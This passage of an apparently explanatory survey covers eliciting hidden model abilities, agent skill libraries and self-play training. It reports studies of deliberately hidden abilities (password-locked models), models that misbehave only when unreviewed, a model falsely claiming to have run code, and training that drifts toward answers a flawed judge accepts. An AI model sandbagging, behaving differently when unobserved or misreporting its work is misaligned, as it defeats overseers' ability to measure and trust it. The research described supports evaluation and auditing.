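The smaller models did get better at predicting reasoning text they had not trained on. EDL is calculated from this kind of prediction, so it could be positive for a model that had learned to sound like R1 without reasoning any better. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL doesn't show how an improvement came about. Anyone who uses it to study an ability should therefore also check whether the model solves more problems.

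The 29 examples also came from a different model. The small amount of training data is good evidence that the large Qwen model already had most of what it needed, but it doesn't show that the model would have produced such examples itself.

### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model could do before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, using the score with the password as the ceiling.

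In the programming test, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A letter from A to D gives a model much less to learn from than a long worked answer, and is easier to memorise.

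The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they were often wrong, or in a style the model couldn't imitate well, performance stayed below the ceiling no matter how many were used. Answers written by the same strong model whose ability the researchers had hidden worked best, and always brought performance very close to the ceiling. Training on one kind of problem also improved performance on others, and could even unlock abilities locked with a different password.

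These locks may have been unusually easy to remove, since fine-tuning had added them and left the full ability intact. *The Elicitation Game*, published at ICML in 2025, later used circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing, to create models that resist elicitation better than password-locked ones. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. Fine-tuning worked best overall.

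In the latest version of the idea, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a fault that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the fault, updating only a random 5% of the parameters. The models that already had the fault learned to show it more strongly. If the researchers updated too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and if they updated too many, both did.

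The same pattern appeared in a model with a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompt that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training only 5% of the trainable parameters brought the false claims to 64% of the level produced by training all of them, and the other two behaviours to 0% of that level.

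A comparison by Kane and colleagues shows why difficulty learning a behavior doesn't prove that the underlying ability is missing. Google's Gemma 3 learned to express distress with 5% of the trainable parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can write Greek when asked, but it didn't do so by default. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

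### Whether a log entry could unlock an ability

If one worked example can unlock an ability, then a discovery log containing a successful transcript may give a reader most of what they need to use that ability. It would then matter who can read the log and whether its owners release it. But none of these studies took its examples from such a log. Their designers chose tasks they knew a model could do well, and mostly used demonstrations they had reason to trust.

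There is some reason to think the inference holds. A log of a model's own successes contains the kind of demonstration that worked best on password-locked models, since the model can certainly imitate what it wrote itself. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) offers some support in ordinary models. The researchers put a model's own predictions into its prompt as examples, repeated the process, and required the predictions to be logically consistent. This closed 83–100% of the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly answered ones. The result no longer held when they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, because correct answers then helped much more than the model's own.

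A model's own success also contains very little information that the model lacked. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 7 bits are enough to identify the correct attempt to someone who can generate the same list. So in principle, a log can be extremely valuable even though each entry adds almost nothing to the model's knowledge. But those bits identify one solution to one problem, which may or may not help with other problems.

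In Automated Capability Discovery, a success means at least three right answers in five with an ordinary prompt. Unlike with a password-locked model, anyone who has the task instructions can therefore already get the same result most of the time without any training. For these entries, the valuable part of the log may be the task description, since the transcript can only help with the remaining failures.

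A transcript could matter more for tasks that the model solved once or twice in five attempts. These count as failures in the log, but if the log keeps every attempt, it also contains a solution. Lucky guesses and scoring errors are also most likely on these tasks. The automated judge in those experiments was too generous on hard tasks, and the password-locked models show the effect of training on demonstrations that are often wrong. Someone who used a single unchecked transcript might well be training the model on a mistake.

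The benefit may not carry over to other models either. A transcript from a large model could help another large model a lot but not help a small one at all, as happened with the 29 examples from R1. If Morris and colleagues are right about demonstrations, the scoring function in the entry may be more useful than the transcript, since reinforcement learning needs a much smaller change to the weights than learning to copy a solution.

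The inference is plausible for large models and correct transcripts, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could choose tasks that a model solves 20% to 80% of the time and write new tasks of the same kind. They could then fine-tune one copy of the model on a single successful transcript, a second on a failed attempt at the same task, and a third on a successful transcript from an unrelated task. If only the first copy improved on the new tasks, the transcript must have contained something specific to the ability. If all three improved by about the same amount, they had probably just learned a better style of answering.

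## Discoveries kept in scaffolds and skill libraries

A model can get better at a task without changing its weights if its prompt includes a method that works. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find places at risk of flooding in US river records. Agents tended to improvise their own statistics, and 1.9% of runs passed. When they also had a file naming the standard statistical method and the functions that carry it out, 68.5% of runs passed.

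Developers call a file like this a skill. It contains instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts. A skill library stores procedures that an agent has written and can retrieve for later tasks. A person wrote the flood file, but agents can also write skills based on their own successes. A self-exploration loop that does this saves its discoveries so the next run can use them.

### From a success to a stored skill

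An early example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. As Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Voyager set itself increasingly complex tasks. When it succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate for a library of skills written as code.

GenericAgent, from April 2026, applies the same cycle to ordinary computer work with files, browsers and terminals. Its default trigger prompts the agent every six minutes to consult its exploration procedure. The agent picks a task, searches its library for anything relevant, and tries a solution in a temporary directory. If an attempt fails, it makes a small correction and tries again. If that fails too, it changes strategy or looks for missing information, and as a last resort it asks a person.

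After a success, the agent writes down the steps, the conditions they require, the common failures and how to recover from them. Recurring subtasks gradually become scripts. The agent also writes reports on failed experiments so that later planning can avoid the same dead ends.

Before storing information, the agent applies a rule called "No Execution, No Memory". It keeps only what a successful tool call has confirmed, and discards guesses and abandoned approaches. This rule can still let wrong information through, because a script can run without an error and produce a wrong answer.

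GenericAgent stores facts, procedures and raw session records separately and keeps a short index of them. A new task's prompt contains the index but none of the procedures, and the agent opens a procedure when its index entry looks relevant. After the developers had installed 20 skills and used them heavily, a one-word greeting produced a prompt of 2,298 tokens, compared with 22,821 in the same test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The library can therefore grow without making every prompt much longer.

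Short entries may also work better than long ones. On a set of tasks about dangerous goods, GenericAgent succeeded 13.9% of the time with no stored procedure, 52.4% with the full 575-token procedure, and 66.5% with a condensed 165-token version. The procedure came from the benchmark, though, so this is evidence about how to store a method rather than how to discover one.

A library can also hold parts of a solution for the agent to combine later, which makes barrier-crossing possible.

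### How GenericAgent decides what to explore

GenericAgent's skill tree groups skills into categories, such as web automation and data processing, and counts how often the agent uses each skill. To choose what to explore, the agent gives every candidate task a score:

S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I

B is breadth, D is depth, U is utility and I is innovation. The model itself estimates utility (how useful the skill would be in practice) and innovation (how new the technique or domain is) on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two come from the skill tree:

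B = 10 × max(0, 1 − n/(m + 1))

D = 10 × u/(u_max + 1)

Here n is the number of skills in the task's category, m is the average number per category, u is how often the agent has used the skill in question, and u_max is the count for its most-used skill.

Suppose the average category has five skills and the most-used skill has nine uses. Developing a new skill in a category that has only one scores 8.3 for breadth and 0 for depth. If the model rates this task 7 for utility and 6 for innovation, the total is 5.8. Improving the most-used skill, which belongs to a category of ten, scores 0 for breadth and 9 for depth. If the model rates it 7 for utility and 3 for innovation, the total is 4.5. The agent would therefore develop the new skill first.

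Depth matters most for amplification because it leads the agent back to abilities it already uses, but it has one of the two lowest weights. The agent increases usage counts at the end of an exploration task, so practising a skill may make further practice more likely.

The weights are supposed to adapt. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the system cuts the weight of that task's dominant dimension by 10%. If a task scored below 5 and the agent used the skill more than five times, the system raises that weight by 10%. The developers say they don't yet have enough data to show that this works. The downward correction may rarely apply to new skills, because a skill with no uses gets 0 for depth and can score at most 8.0 under the starting weights.

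Unlike Automated Capability Discovery, GenericAgent uses the same record to choose its next task and to carry it out. Exploring its abilities therefore also changes what it can do on the next attempt, so measurement and improvement are not separate stages.

### What stored skills add

GenericAgent's best-documented gain is in efficiency, on tasks the model could already do. Its developers gave it nine similar research tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first took 7.5 minutes, 32 calls to the model and about 222,000 tokens. By the fifth, a written procedure had reduced token use to about 36,000. The agent then turned the procedure into code, and the ninth task took 98 seconds, five calls and 23,000 tokens, about a tenth of the tokens used for the first.

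These experiments used repeated tasks that people had chosen. They didn't test whether the skills GenericAgent finds while idle help with later work, so the most distinctive part of its design remains unproven.

Research on robots provides better evidence about reliability. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) built RoboSkill, in which a general-purpose model writes code to control a robot arm. After a task, the model turns its records into a skill with advice, scripts and notes on failures. In one example, the model couldn't judge the height of a table from camera images, so it lowered the gripper until it touched the surface. A script for doing this can go into the library along with the lesson.

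The main experiment used ten simulated tasks, such as putting two cans in a basket. The models built skills from one starting arrangement of each task and then attempted four others. They had up to four hours for each and could restart any number of times.

| Model | First-try success without skills | First-try success with skills | Eventual success without skills | Eventual success with skills |
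|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 52.5% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four models would nearly always have succeeded eventually without the skills. For them, the skills mainly saved time and helped them succeed on the first try instead of after several. Opus 5's average time fell from 81 minutes to 22. This looks much more like eliciting a capability than creating one, although the skills make a large practical difference.

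With a single skill for the task at hand, the model Sol succeeded on the first try 67.5% of the time. When Xie and colleagues removed the skill's scripts and left the advice, this fell to 15.0%, lower than with no skill at all. First-try success barely changed for the other three models, but all four took longer without the scripts.

More skills and more practice didn't always help either. Letting the models choose up to three skills instead of using one raised first-try success for three models but lowered Sol's from 67.5% to 52.5%. In a separate test of repeated updates, Opus scored 78% with its initial skill, 82% after one revision and 80% after two.

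*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on correcting skills that are already in the library. It also trains the weights of its model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so its headline results combine gains from the library and the weights. In one test, however, the researchers froze the trained model and changed only the library. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the model succeeded 78.6% of the time without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The changes made to the library during training therefore added 6.3 percentage points.

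The model had trained with skills in its prompt, so it might have come to depend on them, which would exaggerate their value. But a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without skills scored 77.6%, about the same as the frozen model without its library. This suggests that any dependence did little to lower the frozen model's score.

Each skill in Skill-V can have a checklist of behaviour that software can observe. A run passes if it satisfies at least 70% of the checklist by weight and breaks no strict rule. The system compares this result with whether the run succeeded at the task. If runs that fail the task keep passing the checklist, the checklist is probably too lenient, and if runs that succeed keep failing it, it is probably too strict. A language model then proposes a revision, which the system accepts only if it matches past outcomes at least as well as the old checklist.

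When Ma and colleagues switched off this comparison with past outcomes, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of ten. Nine of the 46 made the match worse on at least one measure, and success fell from 95.3% to 75.0%. Another version, which added new skills but never corrected old ones, scored 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for a library that never changed.

These ablations overstate what the library contributes. The version with an unchanging library scored 73.4%, while the frozen model scored 89.0% with the initial library. The models must have learned different things during training, so the 6.3-point gain is a better measure of how much revising skills helps.

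### When models write skills without testing them

SkillsBench provides the clearest evidence against self-written skills. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity, and a program checks whether each result passes. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and scaffold improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues report that, in the February 2026 results, skills the models wrote for themselves lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points compared with no skills, while human-written skills raised them by 16.2. Only one combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, improved with self-written skills, by 1.4 points. In the current version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered newer models' scores further, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

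In SkillsBench, one session read the task and wrote a skill, under instructions not to solve the task directly. A fresh session then tried to solve the task using that skill. The skill was therefore the model's prediction of what would work, whereas a self-exploration loop would normally write a skill after a success. This makes SkillsBench strong evidence against storing untested advice, but much weaker evidence against storing discoveries.

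Li and colleagues read a small number of runs to see what had gone wrong, mostly choosing cases with large differences in results. In one, a skill stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the solver calculated a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the error was partly a matter of interpretation. In another, writing the skill used up the run before the solver had produced its answer. The clearest success was a skill that served as an answer key for one task, listing the exact components to fix and the labels the test would check.

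GPT-5.5 and Gemini never mentioned the skill in 10 of the 12 runs examined. This explains why the skills didn't help, but an unread file can't lower a score by 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about one point of the drop for GPT-5.5 and three for Gemini. Something else about the set-up probably contributed, so the evidence that the skills lowered scores is stronger than the estimate of how much.

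Good skills can also fail because an agent has trouble finding or using them. SkillsBench puts the right files in the agent's workspace from the start. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of its tasks under more realistic conditions, including some where agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially as agents had to make more of the choices themselves, even when the human-written skills were still available.

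### Why a reliable check matters

In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much testing skills can change the result. They had three models write a skill for each of 207 tasks before attempting any of the tasks. As in SkillsBench, these untested skills helped little. GPT-5.5 solved 90 tasks with them and 88 without, Opus 4.8 solved 90 and 85, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 71 and 73.

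Each model could then revise the skill for each task it had failed up to five times. After each run, a program reported whether the result passed, and a model labelled every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run. These labels help distinguish a wrong instruction from a good one that the agent ignored. For example, if an agent skips a currency conversion because every order is in euros, the model can revise the skill to require the conversion even then. With revision, the three models solved 143, 146 and 134 tasks.

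The models revised and tested each skill on the same task, so these gains don't show that a skill would help with anything else. Revision also stopped at the first pass, so a lucky run could look like a repair. To check for luck, Tan and colleagues took the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its initial skills, froze the revised skills and ran the tasks three more times. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 7.0 tasks per repeat with the initial skills and 22.0 with the revised ones. An older revision method had seemed to repair 17 tasks, but its skills led to an average of only 7.3 passes, so nearly all its apparent progress was luck.

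Whether self-written skills help seems to depend on checkable outcomes, because an agent that can't tell a good procedure from a bad one stores both. A bad procedure can do more damage once stored than it did in a single run, since later runs may follow it without question. A check also gives the agent a reason to keep revising a skill that reads well but doesn't work.

Another possible explanation is that the revised skills drew on both the test results and the experience of attempting the task, while the untested skills drew on neither. Having an agent revise skills after seeing its earlier runs, but not their results, would separate the two effects. Tan and colleagues suggest revising skills from such records as a next step, since their instruction labels don't depend on the outcome.

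Revising a skill in this way is a limited form of scaffold search, in which software tries changes to the prompts, tools or control code around a fixed model and keeps those that score better. The search may find changes that work only on the tasks it optimizes for, so the fairest test is on tasks it never used. The robot experiments include a small test of this kind, in which the models received a skill from a different task. Sol's first-try success rate rose from 30% to 44%, while Opus 5's fell from 60% to 56%, and both finished sooner on average.

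GenericAgent's developers think a future version could search over its own scaffold, because its core is only about 3,300 lines of code, short enough for the agent to read and modify. They leave this search as an open problem.

### Whose capability it is

On one view, a scaffold reveals a latent ability of the model when the model fails at a task on its own but succeeds with a skill from its library. The skill is only a text file, which the model still has to understand, adapt and carry out. The same human-written skills added 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 and only 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is hard to explain if the ability is in the files.

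The opposing view is that the model and scaffold together form a new system, with abilities that neither has alone. The skill library may contain facts that aren't in the weights, such as the height of a particular table, and scripts that do work the model would otherwise have to do itself. The choice of scaffold also affects performance. With the same human-written skills, Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of SkillsBench runs in the Claude Code scaffold and 53.1% in OpenHands.

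A skill that transfers to a different model seems to favour the second view. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol skills that GPT-6 Astra had written for six easy tasks on real robots. Sol's successes rose from 4 to 21 in 30 trials, including a rise from 0 to 5 in the five trials of pressing a button. Since the two models share no memory, whatever Astra had learned about these tasks must have reached Sol through the skill files.

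A defender of the first view can reply that Sol had the ability all along. Five failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20. The file's transfer shows that it helped both models, but it doesn't show whether the file supplied the method or prompted them to use one they already knew, since even a bare instruction to reason before answering can work on many models.

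Giving the model more attempts without the better skill helps to settle this. Tan and colleagues ran the initial, untested skills five more times on all 87 SkillsBench tasks:

| Model | Solved by the initial skill, one run | Solved by the initial skill at least once in five more runs | Solved with up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 48 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8 | 34 | 44 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 45 | 54 |

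Retrying alone matched at least half of the gain in every case. That part of the gain fits the latent view, because the models could already solve those tasks within a similar number of attempts. The other 9 to 11 tasks per model more likely reflect abilities of the combined system, though the models might have solved some of them with a few dozen more attempts.

Some of what a skill contains doesn't transfer to other models. On the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had first failed, Opus 4.8 solved 26 with skills revised on its own runs and 17 with GPT-5.5's skills. DeepSeek solved 22 with its own revised skills and 18 with GPT-5.5's. The borrowed skills still beat each model's own untested skills, which solved nine tasks. But the untested skills had done worse than no skill at all, so this comparison overstates the benefit of borrowing.

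The part that failed to transfer may consist largely of corrections for one model's habits. If GPT-5.5 tends to overlook a certain instruction, a more emphatic version may help it but be useless to Opus. The new wording adds almost nothing to what GPT-5.5 knows about the task, so it can reasonably be said to reveal an ability the model already had. A skill that works with only one model may therefore reflect that model's ability rather than the scaffold.

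A skill can also fail to transfer because the second model lacks an ability the skill depends on. For example, a script for controlling a robot doesn't help a model that can't adapt it to a new scene. In that case, the first model's performance depends on both the script and the model's own ability to adapt it, so it would be a mistake to credit either alone.

Neither view is right about every skill. A claim about a scaffolded ability should therefore report how well the model does without the library when given as many attempts as were used to build it, and how well other models do with the same files. For example, Kimi K3 succeeded on its first try at the simulated robot tasks only 12% of the time, but 42% to 66% of the time with skills written by the four stronger models. One model's search had made another model more reliable with little more work than copying a file. This is also why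 some people worry that publishing scaffolds speeds up AI progress.

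## Discoveries reused as training data

A skill file helps only if an agent finds it and reads it. If a developer trains the model on its own successes instead, the gain goes into the weights, and everyone who later uses the model gets it without needing a skill library. In self-play training, a model invents tasks, and it or a copy of it learns from them. Researchers borrowed the term from programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves.

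### Turning an evaluation loop into a training loop

An evaluation loop such as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) needs few changes to become a training loop. A developer only has to train the subject on the transcripts the judge passed, then use the updated subject in the next round. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated environments that developers use both to evaluate agents and to train them.

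*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop of this kind for agents that browse the web. The proposer suggests things a person might want to do on a website, sometimes knowing only the site's name. The agent works from screenshots, writes down its reasoning before each action, and has ten steps to finish. The evaluator scores each attempt 1 or 0 based on the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the reasoning and actions from its successful runs, but doesn't change the proposer or evaluator. Those two together do the scientist's job in ACD, and the agent has the role of the subject, except that it learns.

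In the version presented at ICML 2025, Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of around 50% on unseen tasks and websites. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, an agent built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVa-1.6 improved from 14.9% to 22.3%, and a 34-billion-parameter version improved from 22.2% to 33.0%. On 85 websites where neither agent had practised, the smaller one improved from 9.1% to 16.3% (a relative gain of 79%) and the larger one from 16.1% to 21.4% (a relative gain of 33%).

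Claude 3 Sonnet proposed and judged the training tasks and also scored the WebVoyager tests, so the agent may have learned partly to produce runs that this model scores highly. People who checked samples of the runs disagreed with the model's judgments 8.6% of the time but found a similar overall improvement. On WebArena Easy, where programs check the results, the smaller agent's success rate rose from 18.0% to 24.6%, a relative gain of 37% that is probably more reliable than the WebVoyager result.

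The agent also needed a head start. LLaVa-7B originally completed none of the WebVoyager tasks, and it reached 14.9% by imitating Claude 3 Sonnet.

The judge doesn't have to be better at the tasks than the agent, since it is usually easier to see that a product is in a shopping cart, for example, than to put it there. Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks itself, but the agent improved from 18.0% to 23.1% with it as proposer and judge.

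The method of judging mattered more. When Claude judged every step instead of the outcome, it was too generous, and the trained agent ended up worse than it started. When Claude wrote a checking program for each task, as the scientist does in ACD, it often made up details such as a nonexistent web address, which made most tasks impossible to learn. ACD catches some such mistakes by running each draft on the subject, but its scoring functions would still need to be checked before anyone trains on its archive.

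### Novel tasks and tasks at the edge of ability

A proposer that is good at discovering capabilities may produce poor training tasks. ACD's filter accepts tasks that are interestingly new, whether or not the subject model can learn from them. For example, GPT-4o passed every task in the legal cluster. Reinforcement learning usually compares attempts at the same task, so a task provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same score.

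Self-play systems therefore tend to reward the proposer for tasks that the solver (the model learning from them) only sometimes gets right. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but gives no reward if s is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer.

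| Success rate (s) or agreement (p) | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours tasks that the solver almost never gets right, while R-Zero favours an even split.

A proposer rewarded only for questions of the right difficulty may keep producing versions of one question, so both systems also encourage novelty. R-Zero reduces the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without this penalty, its average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and prompts it to produce different ones. Removing those examples lowered the overall score by 3.0 points, while not training the proposer to find tasks at the limit of the solver's ability lowered it by only 1.4.

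A task can also be difficult because it is noise. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write small programs and another to predict their output, both starting from random weights. They first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by printing random bytes. They instead rewarded programs whose output would change the predicting model's weights in line with its recent progress.

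### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In Absolute Zero, one model writes and solves the tasks. Each task starts from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter supplies the correct output and checks the solver's work, so no model grades the answers. The system runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

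This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training tasks were all about code. Larger models gained more: the 3-billion-parameter version improved by 5.7 points and the 14-billion one by 13.2. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version already scored 46.7. Zhao and colleagues matched that score without using any human-written training problems.

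R-Zero trains two copies of a base model in turns, one as proposer and one as solver, without the interpreter. The proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label. A question enters the training set if between three and seven of the ten answers match its label, and the solver then trains to give that answer.

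If five of ten answers to a question are 12 and three are 10, the system keeps the question and rewards the answer 12, even if the right answer is 10. The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than one picked at random.

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1. Questions from an untrained proposer produced about a third of the gain for the 4-billion-parameter model and two-thirds for the 8-billion-parameter model.

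Other researchers have built on both designs. *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model write questions about unlabelled images and used majority votes as labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across six benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 51.9, compared with 50.8 after reinforcement learning with human-annotated questions about the same images.

### G-Zero and DiagEvo

Majority votes work when answers can match exactly, but they can't settle which of ten short stories is best. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, published in May, use hints instead. The proposer writes a question and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the software then calculates how much less likely that answer would have been with it:

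δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token without hint) − log p(token with hint)]

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A large δ means the hint would have led the solver to answer quite differently. The proposer's reward increases with δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The solver trains to prefer the answer it gives with the hint, so that it eventually answers that way without the hint. It trains only on the half of the pairs with the lower δ, because very different answers can make training unstable.

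The reported gains on models from the Qwen and Llama families include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. The AIME gain is fewer than two of that year's 30 questions. The method's weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the hint improves it, so a misleading hint could also score well. The paper proves that an idealised version of the training approaches the best policy, but the guarantee is only useful if the answers with hints are usually better.

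DiagEvo, introduced in *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding et al., September 2026), comes closest to reusing a discovery log. It extends R-Zero by recording why the solver fails. A separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer, finds the earliest difference in reasoning, and stores a general description of the mistake. The proposer then writes new questions to test for that mistake.

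In one example, the solver had to find x when log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives two values, but one of them requires the logarithm of a negative number. One attempt checked for this and another didn't, so the system stored the failure to check as an active error cause. A later practice question on the same weakness was to solve √(x + 6) = x. An earlier version of the solver had accepted both 3 and −2, but the trained solver tried them in the original equation and rejected −2.

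DiagEvo chooses active causes in proportion to how often they have led to failures, but still uses the questions in some rounds for free exploration. The system marks a cause as mastered when the solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average. Because this test measures only agreement, a solver that always made the same mistake would also pass.

Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 72.3%, compared with 67.8% when Wei and colleagues reran R-Zero on the same model. The model reached 69.5% with free exploration alone, so practice on diagnosed errors seems to account for a few points. Diagnosis and record-keeping took 5.7% of the training time.

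| System | Base model | Benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAE | LLaVa-1.6-7B, after imitating Claude 3 Sonnet | WebVoyager | 7.4 points |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Coding and mathematics average | 10.2 points |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics benchmarks | 6.5 points |
| G-Zero | Qwen and Llama models | AlpacaEval; AIME 2025 | 3.7 points; 5.2 points |
| DiagEvo | Qwen3-8B-Base | Five mathematics benchmarks | 8.9 points |

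All of these gains are amplification, since the models succeed more often on a single attempt, but the scores alone don't show whether any of the abilities are new.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at some hard tasks and gets 10% of them right. A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted data is wrong. This happens even though the judge is correct 94.5% of the time, because there are nine times as many wrong answers as right ones.

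If the success rate is s, and the judge passes a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the share of accepted data that is wrong is

(1 − s)f / (st + (1 − s)f)

For the same judge, this gives:

| Success rate before training | Share of accepted data that is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 85% |

Rare abilities have the most to gain from training, but they also produce the least reliable training data.

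Training on this data could still help. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted mixture exactly, its success rate on these tasks would rise from 10% to 67%. The next round depends on the judge's mistakes. If they are random, the judge will accept about 600 right answers and 17 wrong ones from the next 1,000 attempts, so less than 3% of the new data will be wrong.

But suppose all 45 wrong answers contain a mistake that this judge never detects. In the next round, it passes every answer with that mistake but still only 90% of the right ones. The share of wrong answers in the training data rises to 36%, and by the eighth round it exceeds half. The model is being trained to give wrong answers that the judge accepts, even though nobody intended this.

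Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide some evidence that this difference matters. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and randomly reversed all the test results for a problem some of the time. Reversing 20% of them left the average score late in training within about a point of the 0.890 achieved with correct results, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points.

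Real judges gave more varied results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.900 for actual tests. These comparisons come from single training runs, and they don't show whether the smaller judge did worse because it made more mistakes or because its mistakes followed a pattern. The mistakes of the automated judge in ACD did follow a pattern, since it was most lenient on the hardest tasks.

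### Drift, narrowing and plateaus

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., December 2025) describes two problems in self-play training, either of which can halt progress. In concept drift, the model reinforces its own mistakes and biases until its answers move away from the facts. In diversity collapse, the proposer returns to familiar kinds of task, which leaves the solver with little to learn.

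The DiagEvo experiments measured something like drift. When the researchers removed the error memory and the stricter filter on votes, the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Harder questions may explain part of the fall, but the full system got 75% of the labels right on the same fifth-round questions, so how the solver had trained also mattered.

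Bad tasks can do more damage than bad rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it had written itself. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy then rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward depended only on agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one based on the program's actual output.

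They then admitted a fraction of the programs that should have failed the filter, using agreement as the reward. At 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test tasks hardly changed. As the fraction increased from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 65% to 0.4%. A broader average that included other kinds of task still looked normal at 40%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the drop.

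Random errors can be worse in self-play than in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, where the set of tasks was fixed, because training on a bad task changes the model that writes the next tasks. If the reward depends on agreement among the solver's attempts, a meaningless task can even receive a higher reward than a good one, since the attempts may all give the same arbitrary answer.

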